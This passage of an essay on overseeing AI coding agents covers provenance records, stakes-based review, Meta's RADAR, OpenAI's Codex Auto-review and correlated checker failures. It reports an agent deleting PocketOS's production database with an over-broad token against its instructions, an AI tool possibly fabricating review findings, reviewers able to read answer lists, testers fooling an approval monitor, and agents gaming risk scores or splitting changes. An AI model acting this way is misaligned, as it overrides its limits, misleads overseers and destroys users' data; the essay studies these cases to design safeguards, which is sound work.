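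A report that Deloitte wrote for the Australian government shows what can happen without such a list. The report, which cost about A$440,000, reviewed the computer system that helps penalise welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published it in July 2025. According to the Associated Press, Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, found up to twenty errors in it, including references to academic works that do not exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment. One false reference credited a Sydney law professor with a book outside her field that Rudge had never heard of.

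In October Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed the use of a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It also agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. It did not publicly confirm that AI had caused the errors. The department said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed.

A record with a stored copy behind each citation would probably have exposed these errors before publication. The entry for the nonexistent book would have been empty, because there was no copy to store. A program could also have searched the judgment for the quotation and failed to find it. Disclosing the use of AI in July might have led the department to check the references sooner, but this would not have shown which ones were false.

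The stored copy has to come from a library or search tool, because a model that invents a book can also invent its page numbers. Even then, a genuine source may not support the claim attached to it, so somebody still has to read the passage. The record saves them from having to find it.

### An audit of 900 review sessions

Records can also show that a result lacks a sound basis. In the October preprint *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested whether a second AI model finds errors that the first one misses. Before analysing the results, Song checked the records of all 900 review sessions against the raw files.

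The 540 sessions with a second model had separate timestamps, call durations and the name of the reviewing model. The other 360, in which the model reviewed its own work, had much poorer records. An AI coding tool ran these sessions and transcribed the findings into files without keeping the raw output. In several runs, all thirty files had the same timestamp.

In one run of thirty sessions, 92% of the error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that had written the files. The tool may have pasted real findings into the script to save them, or it may have made them up. Song could not establish that the descriptions were unedited model output, and so excluded the run. The preprint describes the remaining records of this kind as unverified.

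The audit also found that fourteen calls to second models had crashed, timed out or returned unreadable text. The original scoring had counted them as reviews that found no errors. Song could exclude them because the records showed how each call had ended.

Other questions remain open because nobody recorded the answers. Song knows which prompts the experiment's script specified for the 360 sessions, but not which prompts the model received. For the second models, the records show the version Song requested, but not the version the provider ran. One reviewer could read files in its working directory, but no record shows which directory that was. If it contained the list of planted errors, the reviewer could have looked them up. None of the reviewer's findings mentions the list, but Song acknowledges that the reviewer could still have read it.

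In the case of the excluded run, it would have helped if the program that received each model response had saved a copy, with its hash and the time, before any agent could edit it. A signature on the files would not have settled the matter, because the tool that transcribed the findings would have signed its own transcription, and the signature would have been valid whether or not the findings were real.

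### Marks in commits and logs required by law

Many programmers use a much simpler record, a line in the commit message saying that AI helped. Without it, reviewers have to guess. In *An Endless Stream of AI Slop*, Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026) analysed 1,154 posts from Reddit and Hacker News and found developers who looked for emojis in comments or a verbose style but could not prove their suspicions.

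The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, have changed their rule on AI use more than once. They discussed AI at their 2025 Maintainers Summit, and the resulting policy appeared with Linux 7.0 (It's FOSS, *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached*, 2026). In the kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* document, they asked contributors for an "Assisted-by" line naming the AI tool and model version.

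In July 2026 Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, proposed shortening this to "Assisted-by: LLM". He argued that naming the model gave software companies free advertising and added "little or no useful information". Corbet (2026), who looks after the Linux kernel's documentation, circulated the proposal for comment and noted that at least one maintainer deleted such lines before accepting a change. Another developer suggested recording how the AI had helped, for instance with design, code or tests. A separate proposal on the kernel mailing list would have dropped the requirement altogether.

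By September the Linux kernel document contained Brauner's shorter line. The version on the kernel's documentation website has no section on attribution, so the developers may have since dropped the line. Under both versions, an AI agent must not add the "Signed-off-by" line, which contributors use to certify that they have the right to submit the code. A person has to add it, review all AI-generated code and take full responsibility for the contribution.

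The kernel project thus relies more on a named person than on provenance. That is reasonable because its contributors work on their own computers, and maintainers can't verify which model a stranger used. The bicycle-parts company's platform, by contrast, can record the model automatically. If one version turns out to mishandle currencies, the company will need that record to find the other changes that version made.

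Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people recognise when a system may pose a risk or has changed substantially, and monitor it in use. Under other articles, the provider and the organisation using the system must keep any logs they control for at least six months. Under the amending law of July 2026, these duties start on 2 December 2027 for systems in listed high-risk areas, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

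An agent that writes refund code or adds up revenue is not normally high-risk, so Article 12 would not apply to it. Article 12 would apply if the company used AI to rank job applicants. Even then, a log of what the system did would contain less than the record in the table above, because Article 12 does not require a hash of each output or a signed approval.

### Objections to keeping records

Critics say that nobody reads such records. SLSA's own guide says that "provenance doesn't do anything unless somebody inspects it". Supporters answer that a program should read the records before every release and block it if something is missing, so that people need them only after a failure. This works for entries with a known correct value, such as the repository or the list of required tests, but less well for instructions to an agent, which differ with every task. For build commands, which pose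 a similar problem, SLSA advises companies to keep them in a file under version control and verify where the file came from. Companies can do the same with their agents' standing instructions, but a new request has no expected value for a program to compare it with.

A second objection is that records often come from the party they are supposed to check. SLSA's *Build* track addresses this in three levels. At the first, a record exists, which helps with documentation and honest mistakes. At the second, a hosted platform generates and signs the record, which protects it from tampering after the build. The third also protects it during the build, because the platform keeps the signing key out of reach of the build steps. The same arrangement suits agents. The agent platform should write the log and hold the key, and the agent's own account should count only as a comment. This doesn't help with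 approvals, since only the reviewer knows how carefully they read the code.

Privacy is harder to protect. A full log of the refund work may contain customers' names and addresses, and it shows how quickly each employee approves things, which a manager could use to monitor them. The company can put only the hash of the log in the signed record, restrict access to the log, and delete it after a fixed period. But once the log is gone, investigators can't reconstruct what happened from the hash. A hash can also reveal short pieces of data, such as email addresses, because anyone can hash a list of likely ones and look for a match. The company should therefore mix a secret random value into the data before hashing it.

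The cost is mostly labour. If a session's log takes up two megabytes, a thousand sessions a month produce two gigabytes, which costs next to nothing to store. But somebody has to connect the systems, decide what the release program should check for, and step in when the program blocks a valid change because a key has expired. The in-toto project describes its framework as still under development, so a small company may have to build some of the connections itself.

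The organisation could begin with the migration, where a missing record would do the most harm. The agents run their script on a copy of the database, and the test system signs the result together with the script's hash. On the night of the migration, a program checks that the hash still matches and that a backup exists, and records the backup's identifier, before it allows the script to run on the live data. If someone has changed the script since the test, even to fix a typing error, the hash will not match and the script will not run.

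## The case for matching review to the stakes

The company would start with the migration because a mistake there could do it the most harm. In the fifth view, the same reasoning applies to every kind of check. Good reviewers are scarce, so the company should spend their time where an error would do the most damage and leave the rest to cheap automatic checks.

Suppose the agents submit 100 changes in a week and the company has ten hours to review them. If Marta and her colleagues treat every change alike, each gets six minutes, which is enough to check a corrected typo but far too little for a migration. If they leave 90 trivial changes to the tests and the machine reviewer, the other ten get an hour each. This may also reduce approval fatigue, because a reviewer who finds a real problem in every fifth change has a reason to keep reading.

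Supporters add that companies already ration attention, often without deciding how. The company that He and colleagues studied did this when its output doubled. A policy based on stakes would at least let a company choose which changes go unread.

### What auditors mean by material

Auditors have long faced this problem, since they can't check every transaction of a large company. They concentrate on errors that are material, meaning large or serious enough to change a decision somebody bases on the accounts. Under the international standard, the IAASB's *Materiality in Planning and Performing an Audit* (ISA 320, 2010), auditors set a threshold in money before they start. An auditor might choose 5% of pre-tax profit for a manufacturer or 1% of revenue for a non-profit, but the percentage is a matter of judgement.

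The bicycle-parts company can set a threshold for errors in its revenue analysis by asking how wrong the total would have to be for the managers to order a different amount of stock. If the answer is 3%, an error of $36,000 or more is material, because payments in the quarter came to $1.20 million. The orders that the agents counted several times added $180,000, five times the threshold.

Small errors can add up to a material one. Two errors of $25,000 would each fall below the $36,000 threshold, but together they come to $50,000. Auditors therefore plan their work around a lower amount, called performance materiality, to allow for errors they miss or leave uncorrected. If the finance manager chose $20,000, the checks would have to be able to catch either of those errors.

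Some errors matter even when they are small. *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), by the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, discusses a company that overstated its net income by 4% and considered this immaterial because it was under 5%. The staff accept 5% as a first step but not as a substitute for looking at the circumstances. A smaller error may be material if it hides a change in a trend, turns a loss into a profit, raises the managers' pay or conceals an unlawful transaction. It may also hide a broken loan condition. If a company's bank requires quarterly revenue of at least $1.2 million and the true figure is $1,199,000, overstating revenue by $2,000 would hide the breach.

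The staff also warn against letting errors cancel out. If an analysis overstates revenue and costs by the same amount, the profit is right, but a manager who orders stock based on revenue will still order too much. Both documents concern financial statements, so the company does not have to apply them to an internal analysis. They are useful because they separate the size of one error, the sum of many, and the kind of error, which a single threshold would not distinguish.

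### How much a reviewer may miss

Auditors also have a model of how thorough their own work needs to be. It appears in the PCAOB's *AS 1101* (2010), a standard from the US body that oversees the auditors of listed companies. Audit risk is the chance that the auditor approves accounts that contain a material error. It depends on inherent risk (how prone the work is to such an error before any controls), control risk (the chance that the company's own controls fail to prevent or find the error) and detection risk (the chance that the auditor's procedures miss it as well). The standard doesn't give a formula, but textbooks usually multiply the three:

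audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk.

Suppose one in five of the agents' revenue analyses contains a material error, and the automatic checks miss a quarter of those errors. Then 5% of the analyses that reach the finance manager still contain a material error. If the company accepts a final risk of 2%, she can miss up to 40% of the errors that reach her (0.02 / 0.05). Without the automatic checks, she could miss only 10% (0.02 / 0.20). Comparing the total with the card company's statements every night therefore lets her read less closely for the same final risk.

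The 40% has to describe her performance on errors that the automatic checks have missed, and these may be harder to find than most. The company would have to guess all three numbers at first, but even rough guesses show where more effort would help.

### When a review is worth its cost

The same reasoning can include money. Let p be the probability that a change contains a serious error, L the loss if it goes live, c the chance that the reviewer catches it, and R the cost of the review. Without a review, the expected loss is p × L. With one, the company pays R and still loses p × (1 − c) × L on average. The review is worth having if

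R + p × (1 − c) × L < p × L,

which simplifies to

p × L × c > R.

The table applies the rule to two changes that are equally likely to be wrong.

| | New wording on the returns page | Database migration |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a serious error | 5% | 5% |
| Loss if it goes live | $100 | $20,000 |
| Chance that the reviewer catches it | 60% | 60% |
| Expected saving from a review | $3 | $600 |
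| Cost of the review | $15 (ten minutes) | $180 (two hours) |

The company should pay for a person to review the migration but not the new wording. Reviewing the wording is worthwhile only if the chance of a serious error is above 25%, while for the migration the threshold is 1.5%.

The rule also shows when to stop adding reviewers. After one review, the migration still has an expected loss of $400. If a second reviewer would catch half of what the first missed, the second review would save $200 and cost $180, so it is barely worth having. A third reviewer who caught half of what was left would save only $100.

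High stakes don't always justify more reading. If nobody on the staff would spot the yen error by reading the script, c is close to zero and a day of review achieves almost nothing. The company would do better to rely on the migration's invariants or find a way to reduce the loss. The rule also leaves out what a reviewer learns from reading the code, which may be useful long after the change goes live.

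### How Meta's RADAR sorts changes

Meta has applied this idea on a very large scale. Adams and colleagues describe its system for low-risk diffs, RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review). RADAR takes a diff through the following steps and sends it to a human reviewer if it fails any of them.

1. **Source.** RADAR first separates diffs by people from diffs by bots. If a program makes the same mechanical edit everywhere, engineers approve the program once and its diffs skip the risk score and the model review. AI-generated edits get no such exemption. Some of them come from runbooks, which are stored prompts for one type of job, such as removing unused code. A runbook qualifies only if its diffs caused no production incidents in the past 60 days and people seldom reverted or rejected them.
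2. **Exclusions.** RADAR doesn't handle open-source code, code that falls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (the US law on companies' financial reporting), or diffs that need additional reviews.
3. **Diff Risk Score.** A machine-learning model estimates how likely the diff is to cause a production incident and ranks it against other diffs. By default, a human-written diff must be among the safest 5%. In the organisations with the most relaxed settings for runbooks, the limit is the safest 50% for trusted ones and 20% for most other AI sources.
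4. **Model review.** A language model reads the code. It can accept the diff only if every change is of a safe type, such as formatting or added tests, and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10. Any sign of risk, such as a logic error or a security weakness, rules the diff out.
5. **Deterministic validation.** The results of the automatic builds and tests must be acceptable.
6. **Daily caps.** Each runbook may land only a limited number of diffs a day, between 10 and 2,000 depending on its record.
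7. **Delayed landing.** Approved bot diffs wait for a set time before they join the main code, and a person can still reject them.

If a human-written diff passes the checks, its author can land it and have someone review it later. If it also meets stricter criteria, it needs no human review.

RADAR is stricter with people than with bots, probably because a runbook makes one narrow type of change thousands of times and builds up a record, while an engineer's next diff could be anything. The agents at the bicycle-parts company are more like the engineer. They write a refund feature one day and a migration the next, so a good record on one is weak evidence of how they will do on the other.

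### What the results can show

By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 diffs and landed 331,720 of them. Engineers reverted RADAR-reviewed diffs at one third the rate of other diffs, and RADAR-reviewed diffs caused production incidents at one fiftieth the rate.

This doesn't show that RADAR reviews better than people, because it picks diffs that would probably have caused few incidents under human review too. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the Diff Risk Score, gives an idea of how much selection alone can explain. It tested several models on 181,052 ordinary diffs at Meta and 305 that had caused severe incidents. The best model placed 88.5% of the incidents in the riskiest half of the diffs and 11.5% in the safest half. The safest half therefore had about one eighth of the other half's incident rate, although both had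 gone through Meta's usual human review. RADAR's exclusions and its model review select more narrowly still, so selection could plausibly account for most of the gap between one eighth and one fiftieth.

Adams and colleagues acknowledge that their figures are not a causal estimate. They say experts examined the incidents and, apparently, judged that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. This is somewhat reassuring, but such judgements are hard to make in hindsight. A better test would send a random sample of eligible diffs to human reviewers and compare the outcomes. RADAR reviews up to 25,000 diffs a day, so Meta has enough to detect even a small difference.

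The results do support the more modest claim that the incident rate stayed very low among the more than 300,000 diffs Meta let through this system. That is the evidence a company needs before it stops reading such changes, if it can select them as well as Meta does.

Adams and colleagues report that the median time to close a diff was "over 330%" lower with RADAR than with human review, which can't be right as written because a 100% reduction would already bring the time to zero. They may mean that human-reviewed diffs took 330% longer, which would make RADAR's time about 77% lower, or that they took 3.3 times as long, which would make it about 70% lower. The time diffs spent waiting for and undergoing review fell by a more believable 35%.

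### What a risk score leaves behind

Adams and colleagues give the example of a setting at which the score flags 10% of diffs and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Suppose 20 out of 10,000 diffs would cause an incident, close to the rate in Abreu and colleagues' data.

| | Diffs | Would cause an incident | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 12 | 1 in 83 |
| Not flagged | 9,000 | 8 | 1 in 1,125 |

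A diff that the score flags is about 13 times as risky as an unflagged one, so reviewers use their time far better by starting with the flagged diffs than by picking at random. But 988 of the 1,000 flagged diffs are harmless, and approving so many harmless diffs can lead to approval fatigue. If reviewers catch 60% of the dangerous diffs among those flagged, they prevent about seven of the twenty incidents. Eight of the remaining incidents come from unflagged diffs, which reviewers had no reason to examine.

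*Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) reports much better figures, 78.8% recall and 92.6% precision, for a model at Amazon's Prime Video, where about 5% of changes have caused incidents. But precision depends on the share of risky changes in the test data. A model that achieved these figures on data where half the changes were risky would have a precision of only about 40% where 5% are.

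Some experimental evidence suggests that extra attention to flagged code changes, or diffs, affects what their authors do. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial on 15,794 diffs from the riskiest 5% at Meta. Half went through ordinary review. For the other half, the system assigned an additional expert reviewer and asked authors for a reason if they tried to land the diff without resolving the warning. Authors in this group abandoned 13% more diffs, reviewers left 6% more comments, and the share of diffs whose final version fell below the risk threshold rose by 9.6%. Diffs took only 0.45% longer to process.

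That is a small burden for the amount of extra scrutiny. But the trial did not measure incidents, and a lower score shows only that the model rates the code as safer than before.

### Changes to running systems

Reading is a weaker safeguard for operational changes, because their effects depend on data and settings that the change doesn't show. Meta's *The state of the research* (2025) reports that configuration changes, like code changes, are a large source of incidents, but that the models for predicting their risk are less developed.

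For such changes, the company can often reduce the loss from an error more easily than it can find the error. The loss depends on whether anyone can undo the change and on how many customers, records or machines it affects before somebody stops it.

A dry run shows how much the migration will change before it runs on the real database. The agents run it on a copy and report how many amounts changed, how many are missing, and the average payment in each currency. If the average Japanese payment has risen from ¥4,000 to ¥400,000, the database administrator can see that something is wrong without reading the script.

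In a staged rollout, the change reaches a small share of customers first. If that share is s, and the company notices an error during the first stage with probability d, the expected loss is roughly

p × L × (d × s + 1 − d).

If the new refund code handles 5% of refunds at first and the company would notice four out of five errors at that stage, the expected loss falls by 76%. The reduction is much smaller for errors that rarely occur. If one refund in a thousand is duplicated and the first stage covers a hundred refunds, the company has less than a 10% chance of seeing a duplicate. This is why Marta's test deliberately drops the connection.

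Automatic rollback complements a staged rollout. A monitoring program restores the previous version as soon as a measurement crosses a limit, for example when the refunds on any order exceed the payment. This restores the code, but not refunded money or deleted data. The company should therefore make every step of the migration reversible except the last. It adds the new column, fills it, and lets the payment software use it for a month. It then deletes the old column, which is the step that most needs a person's approval.

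Adams and colleagues describe staged releases, monitoring and quick rollbacks as standard practice at Meta, and they warn that their results may not apply to companies that release changes less gradually. If the bicycle-parts company copied the risk score without these practices, it would read less and have no better way to limit the damage.

### Approving an agent's actions while it works

Agents also change systems by running commands during a task. OpenAI's Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can edit certain files and run local commands but can't use the network. An action needs approval only if it would reach beyond the sandbox. This is a simple way to sort actions by their stakes, but it still produced so many approval requests that some users turned the restrictions off. Others wrote overly broad exceptions, such as allowing every command that begins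 with "python".

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's alternative, released in April 2026. When Codex tries to act outside the sandbox, a separate model approves or denies the action based on what the user asked for and what harm the action could do.

An illustrative snapshot of internal use covers 10,000 Codex actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Auto-review examined the other 720, approved 713 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, and stopped and asked the user after the other three. People therefore had to answer three requests instead of 720.

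The snapshot doesn't show how many of the 713 approved actions were harmful. To estimate what Auto-review misses, OpenAI tested it on invented cases in which an overeager agent moved data without permission, weakened security or did something irreversible. It denied 90.3% of these, so about one in ten got through. OpenAI reports that in a sample of real requests that users had approved, Auto-review approved 99.1%. This shows that it seldom blocks what users would allow, but tired users may have approved some of those requests without thinking.

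Trębacz and colleagues write that Auto-review does not guarantee security. Testers deliberately misled it into approving some commands. It also does not review anything that happens inside the sandbox, and a deceptive model could make a harmful request look harmless. A miss rate of one harmful action in ten may be acceptable if the company can undo the result, but it is far too high for actions that could delete the payments table.

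### A deleted database at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, an AI agent deleted the company's production database and backups with a single request to Railway, its cloud provider. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS founder Jer Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

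Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* describes how an agent working in a staging environment, a separate copy for testing, ran into a problem with its login details. It tried to solve the problem itself, using an access token that PocketOS had intended for a limited purpose but that carried broad permissions. It then deleted a storage volume. Railway did not ask for confirmation, and the backups were on the same volume. The most recent remaining restore point was months old. Rental firms lost recent bookings, and people had to reconstruct data by hand.

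Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) quotes the agent's explanation that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. A model's later account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of what went wrong, and most of the other details come from Crane, who blames the suppliers. But the main weaknesses don't depend on anyone's motives: the token allowed too much, nothing delayed the deletion, and the backups were deleted along with the data.

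The agent's instructions forbade destructive commands the user had not requested. The Indian Express's *‘No warning, no confirmation’* quotes Crane's conclusion that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing". PocketOS restored a partial backup. Crane called for stricter controls, better backup practices and safeguards in the infrastructure itself.

A human reviewer could not have stepped in within nine seconds, so the protection had to be in place beforehand. The bicycle-parts company could give its agents a token that works only on the test database, choose a provider that holds deleted data for several days, and keep backups in an account that no agent can reach. Such backups would have cut PocketOS's loss from months of data to perhaps a day's, even if everything else had gone wrong the same way.

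In *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, Antipov (2026) reports a similar case from July, in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's live environment for a test environment and destroyed the database. Backups saved only part of the data.

### Rare disasters, split work and old data

The expected-loss rule works badly for rare disasters. Nobody at the bicycle-parts company knows whether the chance of losing the payments table is one in a hundred or one in ten thousand, and how much review is worth paying for depends on which it is. Averages are also misleading when one loss could close the business. A 50% chance of losing $2,000 and a 0.1% chance of losing $1 million both have an expected loss of $1,000, but a company with $300,000 in the bank could survive only the smaller loss.

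Supporters reply that a person should review some changes whatever their score, just as some accounting errors matter whatever their size. RADAR's exclusions work this way. The company's own list might include any change that deletes live data, alters how much money leaves the account, or gives an agent new permissions. People can apply such a list without estimating probabilities, and it stays short enough for them to take each case seriously.

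Thresholds also encourage people to stay just below them. The SEC's staff wrote about managers who misstate earnings by slightly less than the percentage that auditors would question. Agents can avoid a threshold without intending to. If the company tells them to keep changes small, they may split one risky change into twenty that each look safe. If each has an independent 2% chance of a serious error, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%.

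The company can add small changes together, as auditors do with small items. It can group them by ticket, and by the table or account they affect, then apply the threshold to the group. Grouping won't help if agents learn to lower the risk score itself. Authors in Meta's trial reworked their diffs until the score fell, and in many cases they had probably made the code safer. But an agent that revises its code against a score thousands of times may find wording or structure that lowers the score without reducing the danger, so it shouldn't see the score while it works.

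The objection that I find hardest to answer

concerns old data.

Risk scores are based on past incidents, and people wrote most of the code that caused them. Abreu and colleagues trained their models on diffs from 2022 and 2023. The features in their simpler model included the size of the diff, the number of files, earlier incidents in the same file and the author's experience with the code. An agent has no comparable experience, and its mistakes may be in small, tidy changes that such a model would rate as safe. Abreu and colleagues warn that their models' performance may degrade over time and that they may need periodic retraining.

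Retraining helps only with errors that somebody has recorded, and an inflated revenue figure may never be recorded as an incident because it doesn't interrupt any service. The company can look for such errors by fully reviewing a random sample of the work its policy treats as low-risk. If reviewers examine 300 of these changes and find no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors is probably below 1%, assuming they would notice every one. If they would notice only 60%, the limit rises to about 1.7%. A sample of this size can therefore reveal a badly wrong policy, but it can't confirm an incident rate as low as Meta's.

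### An escalation table for the three pieces of work

The company could fit its policy for the three pieces of work on one page. The amounts and waiting times are examples, and the people named in the table should revise them when an error gets through.

| | Refund change | Revenue analysis | Database migration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst likely loss | Overpaid refunds until somebody notices | Too much stock for spring | Payment amounts lost for good |
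| Can the company undo it? | The code within minutes; the payments only by asking customers | Until it orders the stock | Until it has deleted the old column and discarded the last good backup |
| Automatic checks | Refund invariants, dropped-connection test, machine review | Row counts, comparison with the card company's statements, machine review | Dry run on a copy, comparison of amounts in each currency, confirmed backup |
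| Who approves | Marta, for code that calculates or sends money; no one, for wording on the staff screens | Finance manager | Database administrator |
| When to escalate | A question of refund policy goes to the sales manager; a change to repeated requests goes to a second payments engineer | An unexplained difference of $20,000, or of any size if it affects the loan condition, goes to the accountants | Any deletion of live data also needs Marta's approval |
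| If the approver is away | The change waits | The accountants approve it | The migration waits |
| Release | 5% of refunds for the first week, with a daily limit on the total | Marked as a draft until approved | New column first; old column deleted after a month |
| When to stop | Refunds on any order exceed the payment: automatic rollback | The total no longer matches the ledger: withdraw it and tell everyone who received it | Any amount is missing or reads differently: stop and keep the old column |

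## Whether several checkers miss the same errors

Under the bicycle-parts company's policy, the refund change has to pass the invariant tests, a machine review and a review by Marta. How much these checks protect the company depends on whether they miss the same errors.

Suppose three checkers each miss 20% of errors, and any of them can block a change. If their misses are independent, so that a miss by one makes a miss by another no more likely, the share of errors that all three miss is

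0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008,

or 0.8%. If they all miss the same errors, 20% get through, and the company has paid for two checkers that add nothing.

Most real checkers fall somewhere in between. If two checkers both have a miss rate of m, and the correlation between their misses is ρ (0 for independent misses, 1 for identical ones), the share of errors that both miss is

m² + ρ × m × (1 − m).

If each checker misses 20% of errors (m) and the correlation between their misses is 0.4 (ρ), 10.4% of errors get past both. The second checker roughly halves the number of errors that escape, which may well be worth its cost. But a company that assumed the checkers were independent would expect only 4% to escape, and might release a migration that it would have held back had it known the rate was 10.4%.

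### Errors that are hard for everyone

Checkers can miss the same errors even if they never communicate. The standard explanation comes from research on N-version programming. In this method, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Engineers hoped that the versions would fail independently, as separate hardware components often do when they wear out.

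Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this was unlikely. Let θ be the share of programmers whose program would fail on a given input. Two programmers picked at random both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail is

average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

When some inputs are harder than others, separately written programs fail together more often than independence predicts. The probability that two programs both fail is the square of the average failure probability, plus the variance in failure probability across inputs. Independence would give only the square, and the variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions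 are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time rather than the 25% that independence predicts, although neither coin affects the other.

The effect can be much larger with reviewers. Suppose there are 100 errors, 80 ordinary and 20 subtle. Each reviewer works separately and misses 5% of the ordinary errors and 80% of the subtle ones.

| Expected number of errors | Ordinary | Subtle | Total |
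|---|---|---|---|
| Present in the work | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Missed by one reviewer | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Missed by two | 0.2 | 12.8 | 13 |
| Missed by three | 0.01 | 10.2 | 10.3 |

Each reviewer misses 20% of all errors, as in the first example, but about ten errors get past all three reviewers instead of fewer than one. Nearly all of those ten are subtle. A fourth reviewer of the same kind would find only two of them, so the company should look for a checker that can easily find these errors.

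Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how many versions a very reliable system would need. They assumed that a single program fails on one input in 5,000 and that no input causes more than 10% of programs to fail. Five versions would bring failures below one in a billion if they failed independently, but under their model it would take seventeen. They had no data on how difficulty varies in practice, so seventeen is only an illustration.

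In their model, extra versions can do harm, because if most programmers fail on some input, a larger group is more likely to have a wrong majority. A company can avoid this by letting any single checker block a change, but then false alarms add up. Three reviewers who each reject 10% of good changes would together reject 27% of them if their false alarms were independent.

### The same program by students and by agents

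Knight and Leveson published the classic test of independence, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, in 1986. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar readings to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all of them on a million more and compared the results with those of a trusted version.

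Of the 27 programs, 23 gave the right result on more than 99.9% of the tests, including six that never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the programs had to use. The students' shared background doesn't explain the result well, because each common fault in the preliminary analysis appeared in programs from both universities. Some advocates of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them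 of misdescribing it.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They gave the original specification to five coding agents, running 23 models in total, and asked for the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests and were then run on the million tests. Two or more programs failed on the same test in 429 cases, compared with the 115.36 expected if they had failed independently.

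Ron and colleagues then formed every possible group of three programs and let each group vote.

| | One program | Three that vote |
|---|---|---|
| Mean failures in a million tests | 387.44 | 130.99 |
| Share with no failures | 56.25% | 68.48% |
| Largest number of failures | 10,469 | 419 |

The programs did not fail independently, but voting still reduced the average number of failures by two thirds. Correlation reduces the benefit of a second opinion but does not necessarily remove it. Ron and colleagues consider these results the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with agents is useful.

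The improvement is less general than it appears from the averages, because one very bad program caused more than half of all the single-program failures, and in a group of three the other two could outvote it. Without that program, the mean number of failures per program would have been about 173. The groups that did fail had about 416 failures on average, close to the maximum of 419. Voting therefore tended either to remove all of a group's failures or to leave almost all of the shared ones.

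Most of the shared set comes from one mistake in geometry. Two of the program's conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points. If the points lie almost in a line, that circle is far larger than the smallest one that contains them.

Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. In their detailed analysis, they find ambiguity in only two conditions, both about angles, while the circle conditions seem clear but hard. The company can remove an ambiguity by rewriting the ticket, as Marta did with "list price", but better wording would not make the geometry easier. Knight and Leveson, whose students worked from the same specification, believed that none of the common faults they found came from the specification.

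More random tests would not have been an efficient way to catch the error either. An error that shows on 419 inputs in a million has only about an 8% chance of appearing in 200 random tests. An engineer who knew about the problem could expose it with a single test that used three points nearly in a line.

A broader study also found that voting helps less than it would if programs failed independently. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (July 2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models solve 224 contest-style programming problems in five languages. After they discarded programs that failed basic tests, the share of fully correct results rose from 88% for one program to 90% for three that vote and 91% for five. These gains were 43–44% of what independent failures would have produced. The figure fell below 30% when all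 the programs in a group came from the same model.

Asking a model for an unconventional solution barely changed which tests its programs failed. Failures also overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows, where a second opinion would be most useful. Many of the twelve models were small or old, so the exact figures may not hold for current models.

However, groups of five programs from one model were fully correct 94% of the time, compared with 91% for mixed groups, perhaps because more of the single-model groups came from strong models. Several good checkers with similar weaknesses may do better than a varied group of poor ones.

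### Nine judges worth about two votes

Models that judge work can also make the same errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Kohli counted the majority answer of 100 people as correct. On the main set of 1,000 items, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391.

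The number of independent votes that such a panel is worth follows from the variance of an average. If each of n votes has variance σ² and the average correlation between them is ρ, the variance of their average is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

The average of k independent votes has variance σ²/k. The two are equal when

k = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

For this panel,

k = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18.

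As the number of judges (n) grows, the equivalent number of independent judges (k) approaches 1/ρ, or about 2.6, where ρ is the average correlation between judges. Even a hundred judges with the same average correlation would be worth fewer than three independent ones.

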